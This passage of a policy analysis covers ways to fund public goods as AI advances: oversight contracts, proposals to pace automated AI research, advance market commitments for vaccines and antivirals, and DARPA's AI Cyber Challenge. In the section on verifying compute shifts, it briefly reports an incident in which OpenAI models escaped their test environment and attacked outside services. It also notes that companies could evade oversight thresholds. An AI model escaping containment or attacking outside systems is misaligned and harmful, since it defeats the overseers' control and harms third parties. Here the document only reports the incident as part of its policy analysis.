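Contracts would also complicate CAISI's main job of evaluating the same companies' models. An official who has spent $10 million on a company's monitoring system may be slow to announce that it doesn't work. CAISI could reduce this problem by separating the staff who manage contracts from the staff who test models, much as SecureBio separates its testing of OpenAI's models from the work that OpenAI's foundation pays for.

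Relying on a few suppliers is a further risk, and it applies to grants as well. IFP names only seven leading US AI companies, and fewer have the strongest models. Much of the industry support for Genesis consists of access to company products. If a supplier leaves after a dispute with the government or changes its terms, teams that built agents around its model may have to rebuild and retest them. Cloud companies have already paused donations to NAIRR. A programme can protect itself by paying for access under a contract with a notice period, testing its agents on at least two companies' models, and keeping an open model as a fallback, even a weaker one.

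### Getting companies to move their own capacity

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter argues that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to control the pace is a good response.

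IFP assessed the letter the following month. It found some empirical support for the first claim, but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments, and it complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything. Its own version has two steps. The government and the companies first agree which kinds of automated AI research would be severely risky, and set thresholds. If a company crosses one, it gets an incentive to move chips and researchers to something else, which could be:

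- serving more customers and building new applications
- making AI models safer
- making society more resilient, for example by securing software

IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines now, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and independent testers, so that nobody has to improvise in a crisis. It worries that a frightened public might otherwise support something much cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. IFP isn't saying that resources should be moved yet, and crossing a threshold would only make the government and companies consider moving them.

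#### Who would set the threshold?

IFP would have CAISI do the drafting, but argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a shift of this size. That seems right, but the companies hold most of the information. If CAISI relies on them to say what is dangerous, they may propose a threshold they never expect to reach.

Even with honest advice, the choice of measurement could determine whether a review happens. If the threshold were a clear acceleration in AI capabilities, Anthropic's benchmarks might have triggered a review in August 2026, while Epoch AI's wouldn't have. A threshold based on what companies do, such as letting agents start large training runs without human approval, would be easier to apply. But companies could also avoid it more easily, by having someone approve every run without reading the plan.

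Governments could also respond too slowly. In IFP's most worrying scenario, large jumps in capability arrive every week or even every day, so a committee that takes three months to consider its response would be far too late. The guidelines could make some small steps automatic, such as a temporary limit on new automated experiments, while officials decide on the rest.

#### What would the incentive have to be?

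Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips for automated AI research and thinks each hour of that work is worth $5 to it. Customers would pay $2 for the same hour. To make it move the chips to customer service, the government would have to cover the difference of $3 an hour. Over a year that comes to

20,000 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $526 million

Defensive research that brings in no revenue would need the full $5, or $876 million.

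Part of the $5 comes from rivalry. If competitors are also slowing down, the company loses less by moving its chips, so its own estimate might fall to, say, $3 an hour.

| The chips move to | Rivals carry on | Rivals move too |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $526 million | $175 million |
| Defensive research with no revenue | $876 million | $526 million |

The prices are invented, but two conclusions don't depend on them. An agreement covering all the leading companies is much cheaper than paying one company to stop alone. And companies that can choose where the chips go will use them to serve paying customers. The resulting wider use of AI isn't a defensive public good, though it may well be good for people. A government that wants defensive public goods will have to require a minimum share of the chips for them or pay a higher rate.

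Even the smallest figure in the table is twice CAISI's proposed budget. Besides offering cash, Congress could make a plan for moving resources a condition of federal contracts, or require companies to follow one. A legal requirement would cost taxpayers less, but companies would fight it harder, and IFP is wary of creating a new regulator that somebody could misuse.

The company leaders may be willing to negotiate. IFP notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic have all suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. That support commits them to little until somebody sets a threshold that their own company is about to cross.

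#### How would anyone know that the chips had moved?

Within one country, IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce an agreement without new technology. But the authorities would first need to learn of a breach. Neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models escaped their test environment and attacked outside services. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that same month, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. That would help, but the summaries wouldn't show whether a company had moved 20,000 chips to different work.

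A company could easily relabel its research by describing an effort to improve its agents' coding as a new application for customers, then using the same agents for AI research. Measuring the type of computing doesn't solve this, because AI agents doing research mostly run a finished model, as a hospital does when it uses a chatbot. A meter that can tell training from everyday use might therefore record a move to "wider use" when the company has only given its research agents more chips. CAISI staff inside the company could ask what the agents were working on, and whistleblower protection would give employees a safer way to report a false answer.

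Countries can't rely on inspectors inside a rival's companies, so an international agreement would depend on verification tools that don't yet work well enough. Without an agreement, the time available is short. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones, so they would catch up in about that time if American companies stopped advancing and the others kept up their pace.

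#### What could defenders do with the extra capacity?

A sudden supply of chips is useful only if there is work ready for them, and software probably has the most ready work. IFP supports the Great Refactor, a project that would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Agents could start within days, though maintainers would still have to accept the new code. More scanning for flaws would be much less useful while maintainers are still working through existing reports.

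Researchers are harder to reassign than chips. An engineer who builds training systems for AI models could soon be useful in monitoring or alignment, but would need years of study to run a virology laboratory. The government could prepare by keeping a list of defensive projects that are ready to use more computing, and by paying in advance for the reviewers and laboratory staff they would need. Vaccines would gain the least from such a shift, since trials and factories account for most of the time and money. Vaccine developers would benefit more from a guaranteed buyer for their doses.

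## Can a promise to buy the result bring about vaccines nobody would otherwise make?

A guaranteed buyer matters most for a vaccine whose users can't pay much. In 2004, the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed that donors use advance market commitments (AMCs) to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the first AMC, which was for vaccines against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. The AMC probably got more doses to poor countries sooner. But companies had almost finished developing these vaccines when the donors made their promise, so it is only weak evidence that a promise can get a new vaccine invented.

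### What goes into the contract

| Clause | What it settles | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target product | The disease, the strains, who can take the vaccine and how well it must work | A useless product qualifies, or a useful one doesn't |
| Price and top-up | The price per dose, the donors' addition to it, and the price once the subsidy runs out | Firms stay away, or donors overpay |
| Quantity | How many doses the subsidy covers and how many the firm must supply | A firm collects the money with a small factory |
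| Judge of eligibility | Who decides whether a product meets the target | Donors reject a good product to save money |
| Legal force | Where the money is held and who can sue | Donors spend the money on something else |

The price clause usually has two stages. Donors top up the price of the first doses so that the firm can recover its investment early. In return, the firm agrees to sell later doses at a low "tail price", so countries don't face a large price increase after they adopt the vaccine.

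The quantity clause is hard to write because a subsidy paid per dose may not reward a firm for building a larger factory. Suppose donors set aside $300 million and pay $3 per dose until the money is gone. A factory making 10 million doses a year would collect all of it in ten years, and one making 50 million a year would collect it in two. If the unspent money earns interest for the firm, the larger factory's subsidy is worth no more than the smaller one's. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, prove this for a firm with no competitors and recommend tying each firm's share of the fund to the number of doses it promises to supply.

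Nobody can list every feature that will matter in a vaccine that is ten years away, so a firm might meet the written target with a vaccine that hardly anyone wants. The usual protection is to have the country that receives the vaccine pay a small share of the price. If no country thinks a dose is worth even that share, there are no sales and the donors pay no subsidy. This also protects donors if the vaccine is no longer needed, for example because scientists wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes before a malaria vaccine is ready.

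Kremer and colleagues call this payment a "kill switch" and argue that donors shouldn't control it. Once the money can be spent only for this purpose, a donor and a firm could both gain by trading a useless vaccine and splitting the fund. A donor that also judges eligibility might instead be tempted to threaten to reject a good vaccine unless the firm cuts its price. A regulator or independent panel would be a better judge.

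### Two reasons why firms hold back

The more obvious reason is that poor countries can't pay much, so even a very useful vaccine may not earn back its cost.

The other reason is that buyers have more bargaining power after the firm has done the research. Suppose a dose costs $2 to make, and the firm needs to sell it for $5 to recover what it spent on research and a factory. Once it has spent that money, the firm is better off selling at $2.50 than not selling. A large aid agency can hold out for that price, perhaps with public opinion on its side. A firm that expects this won't start the research. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

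Firms also build smaller factories when buyers can bargain the price down after the investment is made, a problem called hold-up. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a firm with no competitors that keeps half the gains from each sale builds as if factory space cost twice its real price. An advance market commitment (AMC) helps because donors agree to the price before the firm invests.

### How large does the subsidy have to be?

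Let *R* be the cost of research, *T* the cost of trials and *p* the chance that the vaccine succeeds. If it does, the firm builds a plant for *K*, earns an ordinary margin *M* on its sales, and receives a subsidy *S*. The firm spends *R* + *T* whether or not it succeeds, so it goes ahead only if

*p* × (*S* + *M* − *K*) ≥ *R* + *T*

which means the subsidy must be at least

*S* ≥ (*R* + *T*)/*p* + *K* − *M*

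A hypothetical vaccine has *R* = 100, *T* = 400, *p* = 0.25, *K* = 200 and *M* = 300, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The subsidy must be at least (100 + 400)/0.25 + 200 − 300 = 1,900. The table shows how AI could change this minimum.

| Hypothetical case | *R* | *p* | Subsidy needed | Expected payout (*p* × *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.25 | 1,900 | 475 |
| AI makes research ten times cheaper | 10 | 0.25 | 1,540 | 385 |
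| AI picks better candidates | 100 | 0.4 | 1,150 | 460 |
| AI does both | 10 | 0.4 | 925 | 370 |

Making research ten times cheaper lowers the subsidy by 360, while better candidates alone lower it by 750. Better candidates save more because they reduce spending on failed trials, and trials cost four times as much as research. Automated research therefore saves the funder most if it finds candidates that are more likely to work.

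The funder pays only if the vaccine succeeds, so with better candidates it pays less for each vaccine but pays more often. Its expected spending (last column) barely falls, from 475 to 460, but its chance of getting a vaccine rises from one in four to two in five. Halving the cost of trials would lower the subsidy by 800, more than better candidates do, but AI has much less influence on trial costs.

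Rapid progress in AI also makes *S* hard to choose. If donors promise 1,900 in 2026 and AI then cuts *R* to 10 and raises *p* to 0.4 before any firm starts, they will pay 975 more than necessary. Lowering the offer later would make firms doubt every other part of the contract. A better solution is to announce from the start that the subsidy for newcomers will fall by a set amount each year, but stay fixed for each firm once it begins trials. Donors would still have to guess how fast AI will improve, but firms would know the terms before spending anything.

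Cheap research could also bring in competitors. If a rival can use AI to design a similar vaccine soon after the first one succeeds, the first firm may have to share the fund. If it sees equal chances of getting all the money and getting half, it expects three-quarters on average, so the fund has to rise from 1,900 to about 2,530. Kremer and colleagues likewise warn that encouraging several firms to develop a vaccine that doesn't exist yet may substantially increase the total cost. The alternative is to give the whole fund to the first firm and rely on the contract to keep its later prices low, but the contract may be difficult to enforce.

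### The pneumococcal commitment

In 2007, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the UK and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, launched the AMC in 2009.

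Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised *X* million doses a year secured *X*/200 of the fund. In 2010, Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million a year, which entitled each of them to

30/200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

Donors paid this money as an extra $3.50 per dose until it ran out. It covered about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million that each firm had to deliver over ten years. A firm received $7.00 for each of these early doses and at most $3.50 for each of the rest. The receiving countries were to pay $0.20 a dose.

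By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual deliveries had passed 160 million doses. By 2018, nearly half of the target children in eligible countries had received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Gavi adds that complex vaccines like these would normally reach lower-income countries 10 to 15 years after rich ones. Pfizer and GSK had cut their price to $2.90 a dose by early 2020, and later that year the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply its own vaccine for $2.00, 43% below the starting price.

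### How much of this did the promise cause?

The best available comparison for the pneumococcal vaccine is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi helped countries buy both over a similar period, but the rotavirus vaccine had no AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one, 67 million fewer infants would have received it and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

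This is one comparison between two different vaccines, and all three researchers helped design the AMC. They acknowledge that there is no valid way to know when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. They add that vaccination cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained, so the AMC would have been worthwhile even if it had had only a small chance of speeding up adoption.

A rough calculation supports them up to a point. If the AMC caused the whole difference, dividing $1.5 billion by 12 million years of healthy life gives $125 per year. If it caused only a tenth, the figure is $1,250, still below the $1,638 that Kremer and colleagues use as the limit for a highly cost-effective programme. If it caused a twentieth, the figure is $2,500, which is above the limit. These figures leave out the ordinary price of the extra doses.

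MSF thinks the AMC failed at one of its stated aims, speeding up research, because Pfizer's first pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and other firms were already developing theirs. Kremer and colleagues agree that the vaccines were nearly ready. They think the main benefit was larger factories, and suggest that an AMC for a vaccine at an earlier stage of development might do more good. Politicians may not choose such a vaccine, though, because the success could come long after they leave office. Firms with a nearly finished product also have more reason to lobby for theirs to be chosen. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some for vaccines that are nearly ready and some for vaccines that are years away.

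Operation Warp Speed's contract with Pfizer came somewhat closer to the original idea. The US government promised to pay $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, but only if regulators licensed or authorised it. Pfizer could already expect enormous demand from rich countries, however, so the contract doesn't show whether a promise would work for a disease with few paying customers.

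The price is also disputed. MSF says that donors negotiated without enough information about the firms' costs, and that the $1.238 billion Pfizer and GSK received, 82% of the fund, was mostly a subsidy to two large companies. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors needed to know the lowest price firms would accept, which can be well above the cost of manufacture because firms also have to pay for factories and may fear that richer countries will demand a discount too.

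Offering too little could also have been much worse than offering too much, because children would have gone without the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compare the $3.50 price with $2.00. If the savings could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower price is better only if the risk that firms refuse it is below 1.5%. If that year would cost only $150, the lower price is better at a risk of up to about 25%. The case for the higher price is strong only if donors lack very good alternative uses for the money. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the firms would probably have joined for less, since both continued at $2.90.

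MSF's complaint about shortages is harder to answer. Pfizer and GSK built enough capacity for the doses in their contracts, but the forecasts behind those contracts were too low. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. Tying money to promised doses seems to get manufacturers to build capacity, but only enough for the doses the buyer requests.

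Even the $0.20 payment may have done some harm. India didn't start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that full participation by India could have expanded the programme by 53%, so dropping the payment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a 9% chance of achieving that. Donors hardly needed a kill switch for an almost finished vaccine, because they could see what they were getting, but an AMC for an uninvented vaccine would need one much more.

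### Paying for the research instead

CEPI, which is using OpenAI's life-sciences model to speed up vaccine development, relies mainly on push funding. In 2026 the European Union committed €73.7 million to CEPI's work for 2026 and 2027, which CEPI says keeps the EU's annual contribution at its current level.

Push funding can make a purchase commitment smaller. If an organisation like CEPI pays 200 of the 400 that trials cost in the hypothetical with no AI, the subsidy needed falls from 1,900 to 300/0.25 + 200 − 300 = 1,100. The expected payout is then 275, and adding the 200 brings the expected total to 475, the same as the expected payout of the 1,900 subsidy without push funding.

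The choice between a grant and a purchase commitment depends on who can judge *p* better. If the developer knows its candidate is poor and the funder doesn't, a grant may go to waste, but a purchase commitment will discourage the developer from applying. If AI tools help public funders predict which candidates will succeed, grants become less risky. But if the best predictions come from companies' private models and data, a purchase commitment makes more sense.

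CEPI's approach suits the prototype vaccines that scientists would prepare for many virus families between outbreaks. Most of these prototypes will never be needed, so a contract that pays per dose would reward very few of the teams that made them. A vaccine can also receive one kind of funding after the other. The Serum Institute received substantial push funding for its pneumococcal vaccine and then won $75 million from the AMC.

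### Would a developer believe the promise?

A subsidy of 1,900 is enough only if the developer fully trusts the funder to pay. If the developer sees a one in five chance that the funder won't pay, but still expects its ordinary sales, the subsidy has to rise to 1,900/0.8 = 2,375. That increase of 475 is more than donors would save if AI made research ten times cheaper. With both the cheaper research and the doubt, the subsidy would be 1,925, slightly more than the original 1,900.

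The United States gave developers a reason for doubt in August 2025, when its health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, had been funding them. The department said it would shift money to other vaccine technologies, though it let some contracts near completion finish.

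This is an imperfect test of an AMC, because the projects mainly involved push funding for development and the government didn't break a promise to buy a finished vaccine. But a developer relying on an AMC would be more exposed in one way, because it has spent its own money and could be left with nothing, while a developer with push funding has already received money for at least some of its work. Good results on one project also gave little protection against a decision about a whole technology.

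The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that contains BARDA, plans to add up to thirteen newly developed products to the US stockpile of emergency medicines by the 2029 financial year. But ASPR (2026) acknowledges that the stockpile budget hasn't kept pace with the cost of everything the stockpile is supposed to hold, including products that BARDA supported. A firm could do everything BARDA asked and then find that the government couldn't afford to buy enough of its product.

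International donors can change their priorities as well. Development Today's *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (2020) reports that donors moved all the remaining money to a new COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract. Based on MSF's list of payments, about $187 million was left. The donors had an urgent use for it, and the firms with signed contracts kept their shares, but a firm working on a fourth vaccine in the hope of winning some of that money lost its chance.

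A funder can make its promise more believable by putting the money in escrow, an account that a third party controls and can use for only one purpose. Kremer and colleagues show that this restriction is essential, because a funder that can take the money back will treat every dollar of subsidy as a cost when it bargains with the firm, and the fund will add no incentive to invest. They suggest letting firms sue if anyone tries to use the money for something else. A cancellation fee that grows as the firm spends more on trials would also help.

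Even escrow may leave room for hold-up. In Kremer and colleagues' basic model, either side can still refuse to trade after the firm has invested, so the donor can bargain for part of the subsidy. If the firm expects to keep only half, the fund has to be twice as large, or 3,800 in the hypothetical. Kremer and colleagues also consider a purchase guarantee, which lets the firm sell on the agreed terms without asking the donor again. But if the vaccine's target is hard to define, the guarantee would make it harder for the donor to refuse a poor product.

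Escrow ties up money that could do good elsewhere, and governments' budget rules often prevent them from committing money indefinitely. Several governments could share the commitment, so that a change of policy in one country wouldn't end the programme.

### Buying antivirals for an unknown virus

In 2026, IFP recommended that BARDA offer advance purchase commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many related viruses, but it did not specify a price or quantity or define an eligible drug. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a group at the University of Chicago, gives a more detailed proposal in *Advance Market Commitment for Broad-Spectrum Antivirals* (2024).

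The group's first example is a promising antiviral that Pfizer developed during the SARS outbreak that began in 2002 and shelved when the outbreak ended. Pfizer returned to the work after COVID-19 appeared, and patients could get the resulting drug, Paxlovid, nearly two years later. Pfizer had little commercial reason to finish it earlier, because the next coronavirus might have arrived after Pfizer's patents expired. A drug that stopped an outbreak on the first day would also sell far fewer doses than one that arrived after millions of people were ill.

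The Market Shaping Accelerator proposes a $3.5 billion award to cover drug research, initial factory capacity, 20 million doses for stockpiles over 20 years, and another 60 million doses for one outbreak in that period. Countries would receive doses in proportion to what they paid, which would give each a reason to contribute. The group estimates benefits of $3.7 trillion, about 1,000 times the cost. That estimate depends heavily on the drug working against whatever virus comes next, but even if it were 50 times too high, the benefits would be about 20 times the cost.

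Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2024), also wants an international AMC for these drugs. It estimates that having antivirals early could prevent $28.2 trillion of losses in a pandemic like COVID-19, partly by saving millions of lives.

Governments have mostly paid for research. BARDA launched a $100 million antiviral prize in February 2026. Fierce Biotech's *HHS launches $100M antiviral prize to develop broad-spectrum therapies* describes it as part of the Trump administration's turn away from vaccination. BARDA has since raised the total to $150 million, and ASPR (2026) says nine winners will get $2.5 million each to improve early compounds against the virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. The whole prize is about 4% of the proposed $3.5 billion award, so it could help firms find a drug but wouldn't replace a large buyer.

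The European Commission planned a nine-year contract worth about €244 million for new treatments for infectious diseases, with a particular interest in broad-spectrum drugs. It has also begun buying clinical development of flu vaccines. According to European Biotechnology's *Europe accelerates next-generation flu vaccines with €225m innovation procurement push*, the contracts run for 98 months and cover all three phases of human trials. The Commission is buying research services, so it bears much of the risk that an AMC would leave with the developer.

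AI is already helping with early research. An AI-driven antiviral project had released over 80,000 data points and 1,250 crystal structures by 2025 and had helped produce one compound ready for preclinical work, according to DNDi (2025), a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases. A purchase commitment could give firms a reason to take such compounds through trials.

A promise to buy would need to cover a wide range of viruses. An analysis in AAP's *New Data Show Gaps in Antiviral Pipeline Against High-Risk Viral Threats* found potential new treatments in clinical trials for only 6 of 14 high-risk virus families. Eleven families had compounds at the preclinical stage. The other three, including the hantavirus family, which caused an outbreak in 2026, had no new antivirals at either stage.

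#### How can a contract describe the product?

Nobody can test a drug against a virus that hasn't appeared yet, so the contract has to use substitute criteria, such as safety in people plus evidence that the drug works against several known viruses from the same family. A drug could meet those criteria and still fail against the next virus. The kill switch doesn't help much, because a country buying for its stockpile knows no more than the judge about whether the drug will work.

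Automated research could make this worse, because an AI agent that searches for a molecule to pass a published set of tests may find one that works against the viruses in those tests and few others. One remedy is for the contract to name the virus family and the required strength of effect, but let the judge choose some of the test viruses after developers have submitted their drugs. The judge could use existing strains, so nobody would need to create a dangerous new one.

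The funder could also hold back part of the payment until the drug works in a real outbreak. This is the best test, but developers would heavily discount the money. If a pandemic arrives once every 30 to 50 years, as the Market Shaping Accelerator assumes, the chance of at least one within 20 years is between about a third and a half. To replace $700 million of certain payment, the funder would have to offer roughly $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, and more to make up for the wait. It would owe that money only if a pandemic came and the drug worked, and $2 billion would then be small compared with the losses the drug had prevented. But the developer would have to trust the government to pay up to 20 years later, during an emergency, when the government would be most tempted to force the price down.

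## Can prizes get critical software secured?

A prize for software is easier to specify than one for a drug against an unknown virus. If an entrant claims to have found a flaw, a judge can run the entrant's attack within minutes, install the entrant's repair and run the attack again. The funder can then pay at once, so nobody has to rely on a promise of payment for 20 years.

### When does a prize beat a grant?

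A prize has the advantage when the funder can specify the goal and check the result but doesn't know who can reach the goal. Suppose ten teams say they can build a system that repairs software by itself, and trying would cost each team $1 million. One team has an 80% chance of success and the other nine have 5% each. Each team knows its own chance, but the funder doesn't.

If the funder gives a $1 million grant to one team at random, the chance of success is

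(0.8 + 9 × 0.05)/10 = 12.5%

If the funder offers a $2 million prize instead, the strong team expects to win 0.8 × $2 million = $1.6 million, so it enters. A weak team expects at most $100,000 and stays out. The funder gets an 80% chance of success for an expected payout of $1.6 million. This depends on weak teams judging their chances accurately, since an overconfident team would enter anyway.

The first drawback of a prize is duplicated effort. Suppose three teams each had an 80% chance of succeeding. If all three entered, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99%, but together they would spend $3 million, mostly on the same work. The prize would also have to be a little over $3 million, because each team would have only about a one-in-three chance of winning it.

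A prize also excludes teams that can't raise the $1 million beforehand, and it gives the winner no reason to maintain the result unless the rules require it.

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave every US federal agency general authority to run prize competitions, so an agency doesn't need a new law to start one. IFP wants CAISI to use philanthropic money to run prizes for AI verification tools.

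### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on prizes for software security comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Entrants built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the competition's database and the teams' code. They aren't entirely independent, since some work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others at Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest.

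A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 entrants to seven, and DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million. In the final a year later, the finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours on code from 24 real projects, including cURL and libxml2. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. Most of these were new, so an AI model couldn't have memorised the answers during training.

The final had prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, which brought the total for both rounds to $22.5 million. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, each finalist also had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits, which AI companies donated. With this support and the semifinal money, a university team could compete without rich backers. Five of the seven finalists used less than a quarter of their model credits.

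The organisers set the points by how much time a submission would save or waste for the people who maintain the software.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, which proves it is real | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the proof, patch and warning for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

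Speed counted too. A patch was worth 6 points at the start of a challenge and 3 at the deadline, and its value fell steadily in between. In a 12-hour challenge, a patch submitted after three hours earned

6 × (0.5 + 9/(2 × 12)) = 5.25 points

The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. One that was right half the time lost about 6%, which would cut the 5.25 points to 4.92.

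That penalty is mild compared with the trouble a maintainer would have if half of all incoming reports were wrong. Even so, Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points to penalties and finished third with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Without penalties, Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

### How well did the systems do?

The main results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some accounts give lower percentages for the final.

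| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found by at least one team | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched by at least one team | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The improvement is large, but the prize wasn't the only cause. AI models got better during that year, and the final dropped a semifinal rule that a team had to prove a flaw existed before it could score for patching it. That rule had held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them.

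Zhang and colleagues also checked how hard the planted flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software many altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because AI models could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw. For example, some flaws could be reached only by input with a file format or text pattern that random changes would almost never produce.

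Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Much of its lead came from having a system that kept running. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems were competitive early on but stopped after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout. Reliability is worth rewarding, but it affected the scores so much that the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best methods.

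The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, working from the full database, counted 25, with patches for 12. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs, and none were for C, an older language used in much infrastructure software.

The teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws. That is about $6,650 per flaw, excluding prizes and engineers' salaries, or 44 times the average of about $152 per task that DARPA reported. DARPA's figure is lower because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a verdict on an existing warning. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but this is too generous because a bounty normally pays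 for a new flaw. Even at $6,650 per flaw, the systems may still be cheaper than paying people to do the same work.

### What happened to the systems afterwards?

All seven teams released their code, as DARPA had planned. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for teams that integrated their technology into real infrastructure software.

More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its system for the competition's cloud environment, which closed after the final. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four of the seven teams had published a standalone version or instructions for running theirs locally, but nobody could easily combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best patching tool from another.

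Chin and colleagues also found that all seven teams had separately written software to track spending on AI models, apply patches, rebuild programs and test the results. Duplicated effort is worth funding when teams try different ideas, as these teams did for finding and fixing flaws. But seven versions of the same accounting software are mostly waste, much of which DARPA could have avoided by supplying a shared version.

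Chin and colleagues built a common framework that runs on an ordinary machine and caps spending on AI models. The cap matters to volunteers because an uncapped run can cost over $1,000 an hour. They adapted Atlantis to the framework and tried it on eight open-source projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. Much of the group is from Georgia Tech, so this shows that the winners could revive their own system. Regular use by maintainers with no connection to the contest would be stronger evidence of lasting value.

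The people may have had more influence than the code. Trail of Bits, for example, went on to look for bugs with OpenAI, using the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*.

#### Have general AI models overtaken them?

General models can now do much of what DARPA paid teams to build. Even on the flaws planted for the 2025 contest, the gap between a general coding agent and the finalists' systems wasn't enormous. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from February 2025, a proof of each flaw and asked it for patches. It correctly patched 33 of the 63. The finalists together patched 43, but they had to find the flaws first.

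Models have improved a great deal since then. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, whereas Atlantis found ten in eight projects. The two figures come from different code and budgets, so we can't tell from them which approach is better. A fair test would give both the same unfamiliar projects and the same money, then count the repairs that maintainers accept.

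The software around a model may still matter. The security firm depthfirst says its platform found 12 more flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, after Anthropic had scanned it with Mythos. According to the announcement on CIO Influence, depthfirst used older models and about $1,000 of computing, while Anthropic spent about $10,000. depthfirst is promoting its own product, and the result doesn't show that its platform would have found what Mythos found. But it suggests that contest systems could become useful again with newer models.

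A second prize for finding flaws would probably add little now, because Project Glasswing and Daybreak already support that work.

### What changes when the entrants are automated?

In the example with ten teams, the weak ones stayed out because an entry cost $1 million. Suppose AI agents reduce that to $1,000. If the strong team still wins 80% of the time, the others can together expect to win 20% of the $2 million prize, or $400,000. That is enough to make 400 weak entries worthwhile. If checking an entry properly costs $5,000, judging those 400 will cost as much as the prize.

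AIxCC showed early signs of this. One finalist, Fuzzing Brain, had AI write over 90% of its code and came fourth. Another team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The organisers could test those proofs automatically, but a volunteer maintainer would have had to find the one useful report among them.

Patches take longer to judge. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code and a simpler agent write patches for the planted flaws, then kept the ones that passed every automatic check. Experts read these and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong. Running both agents cost $341, but reviewing their patches took two person-weeks. At $100 an hour, the review would cost about $8,000, or 23 times as much as running the agents.

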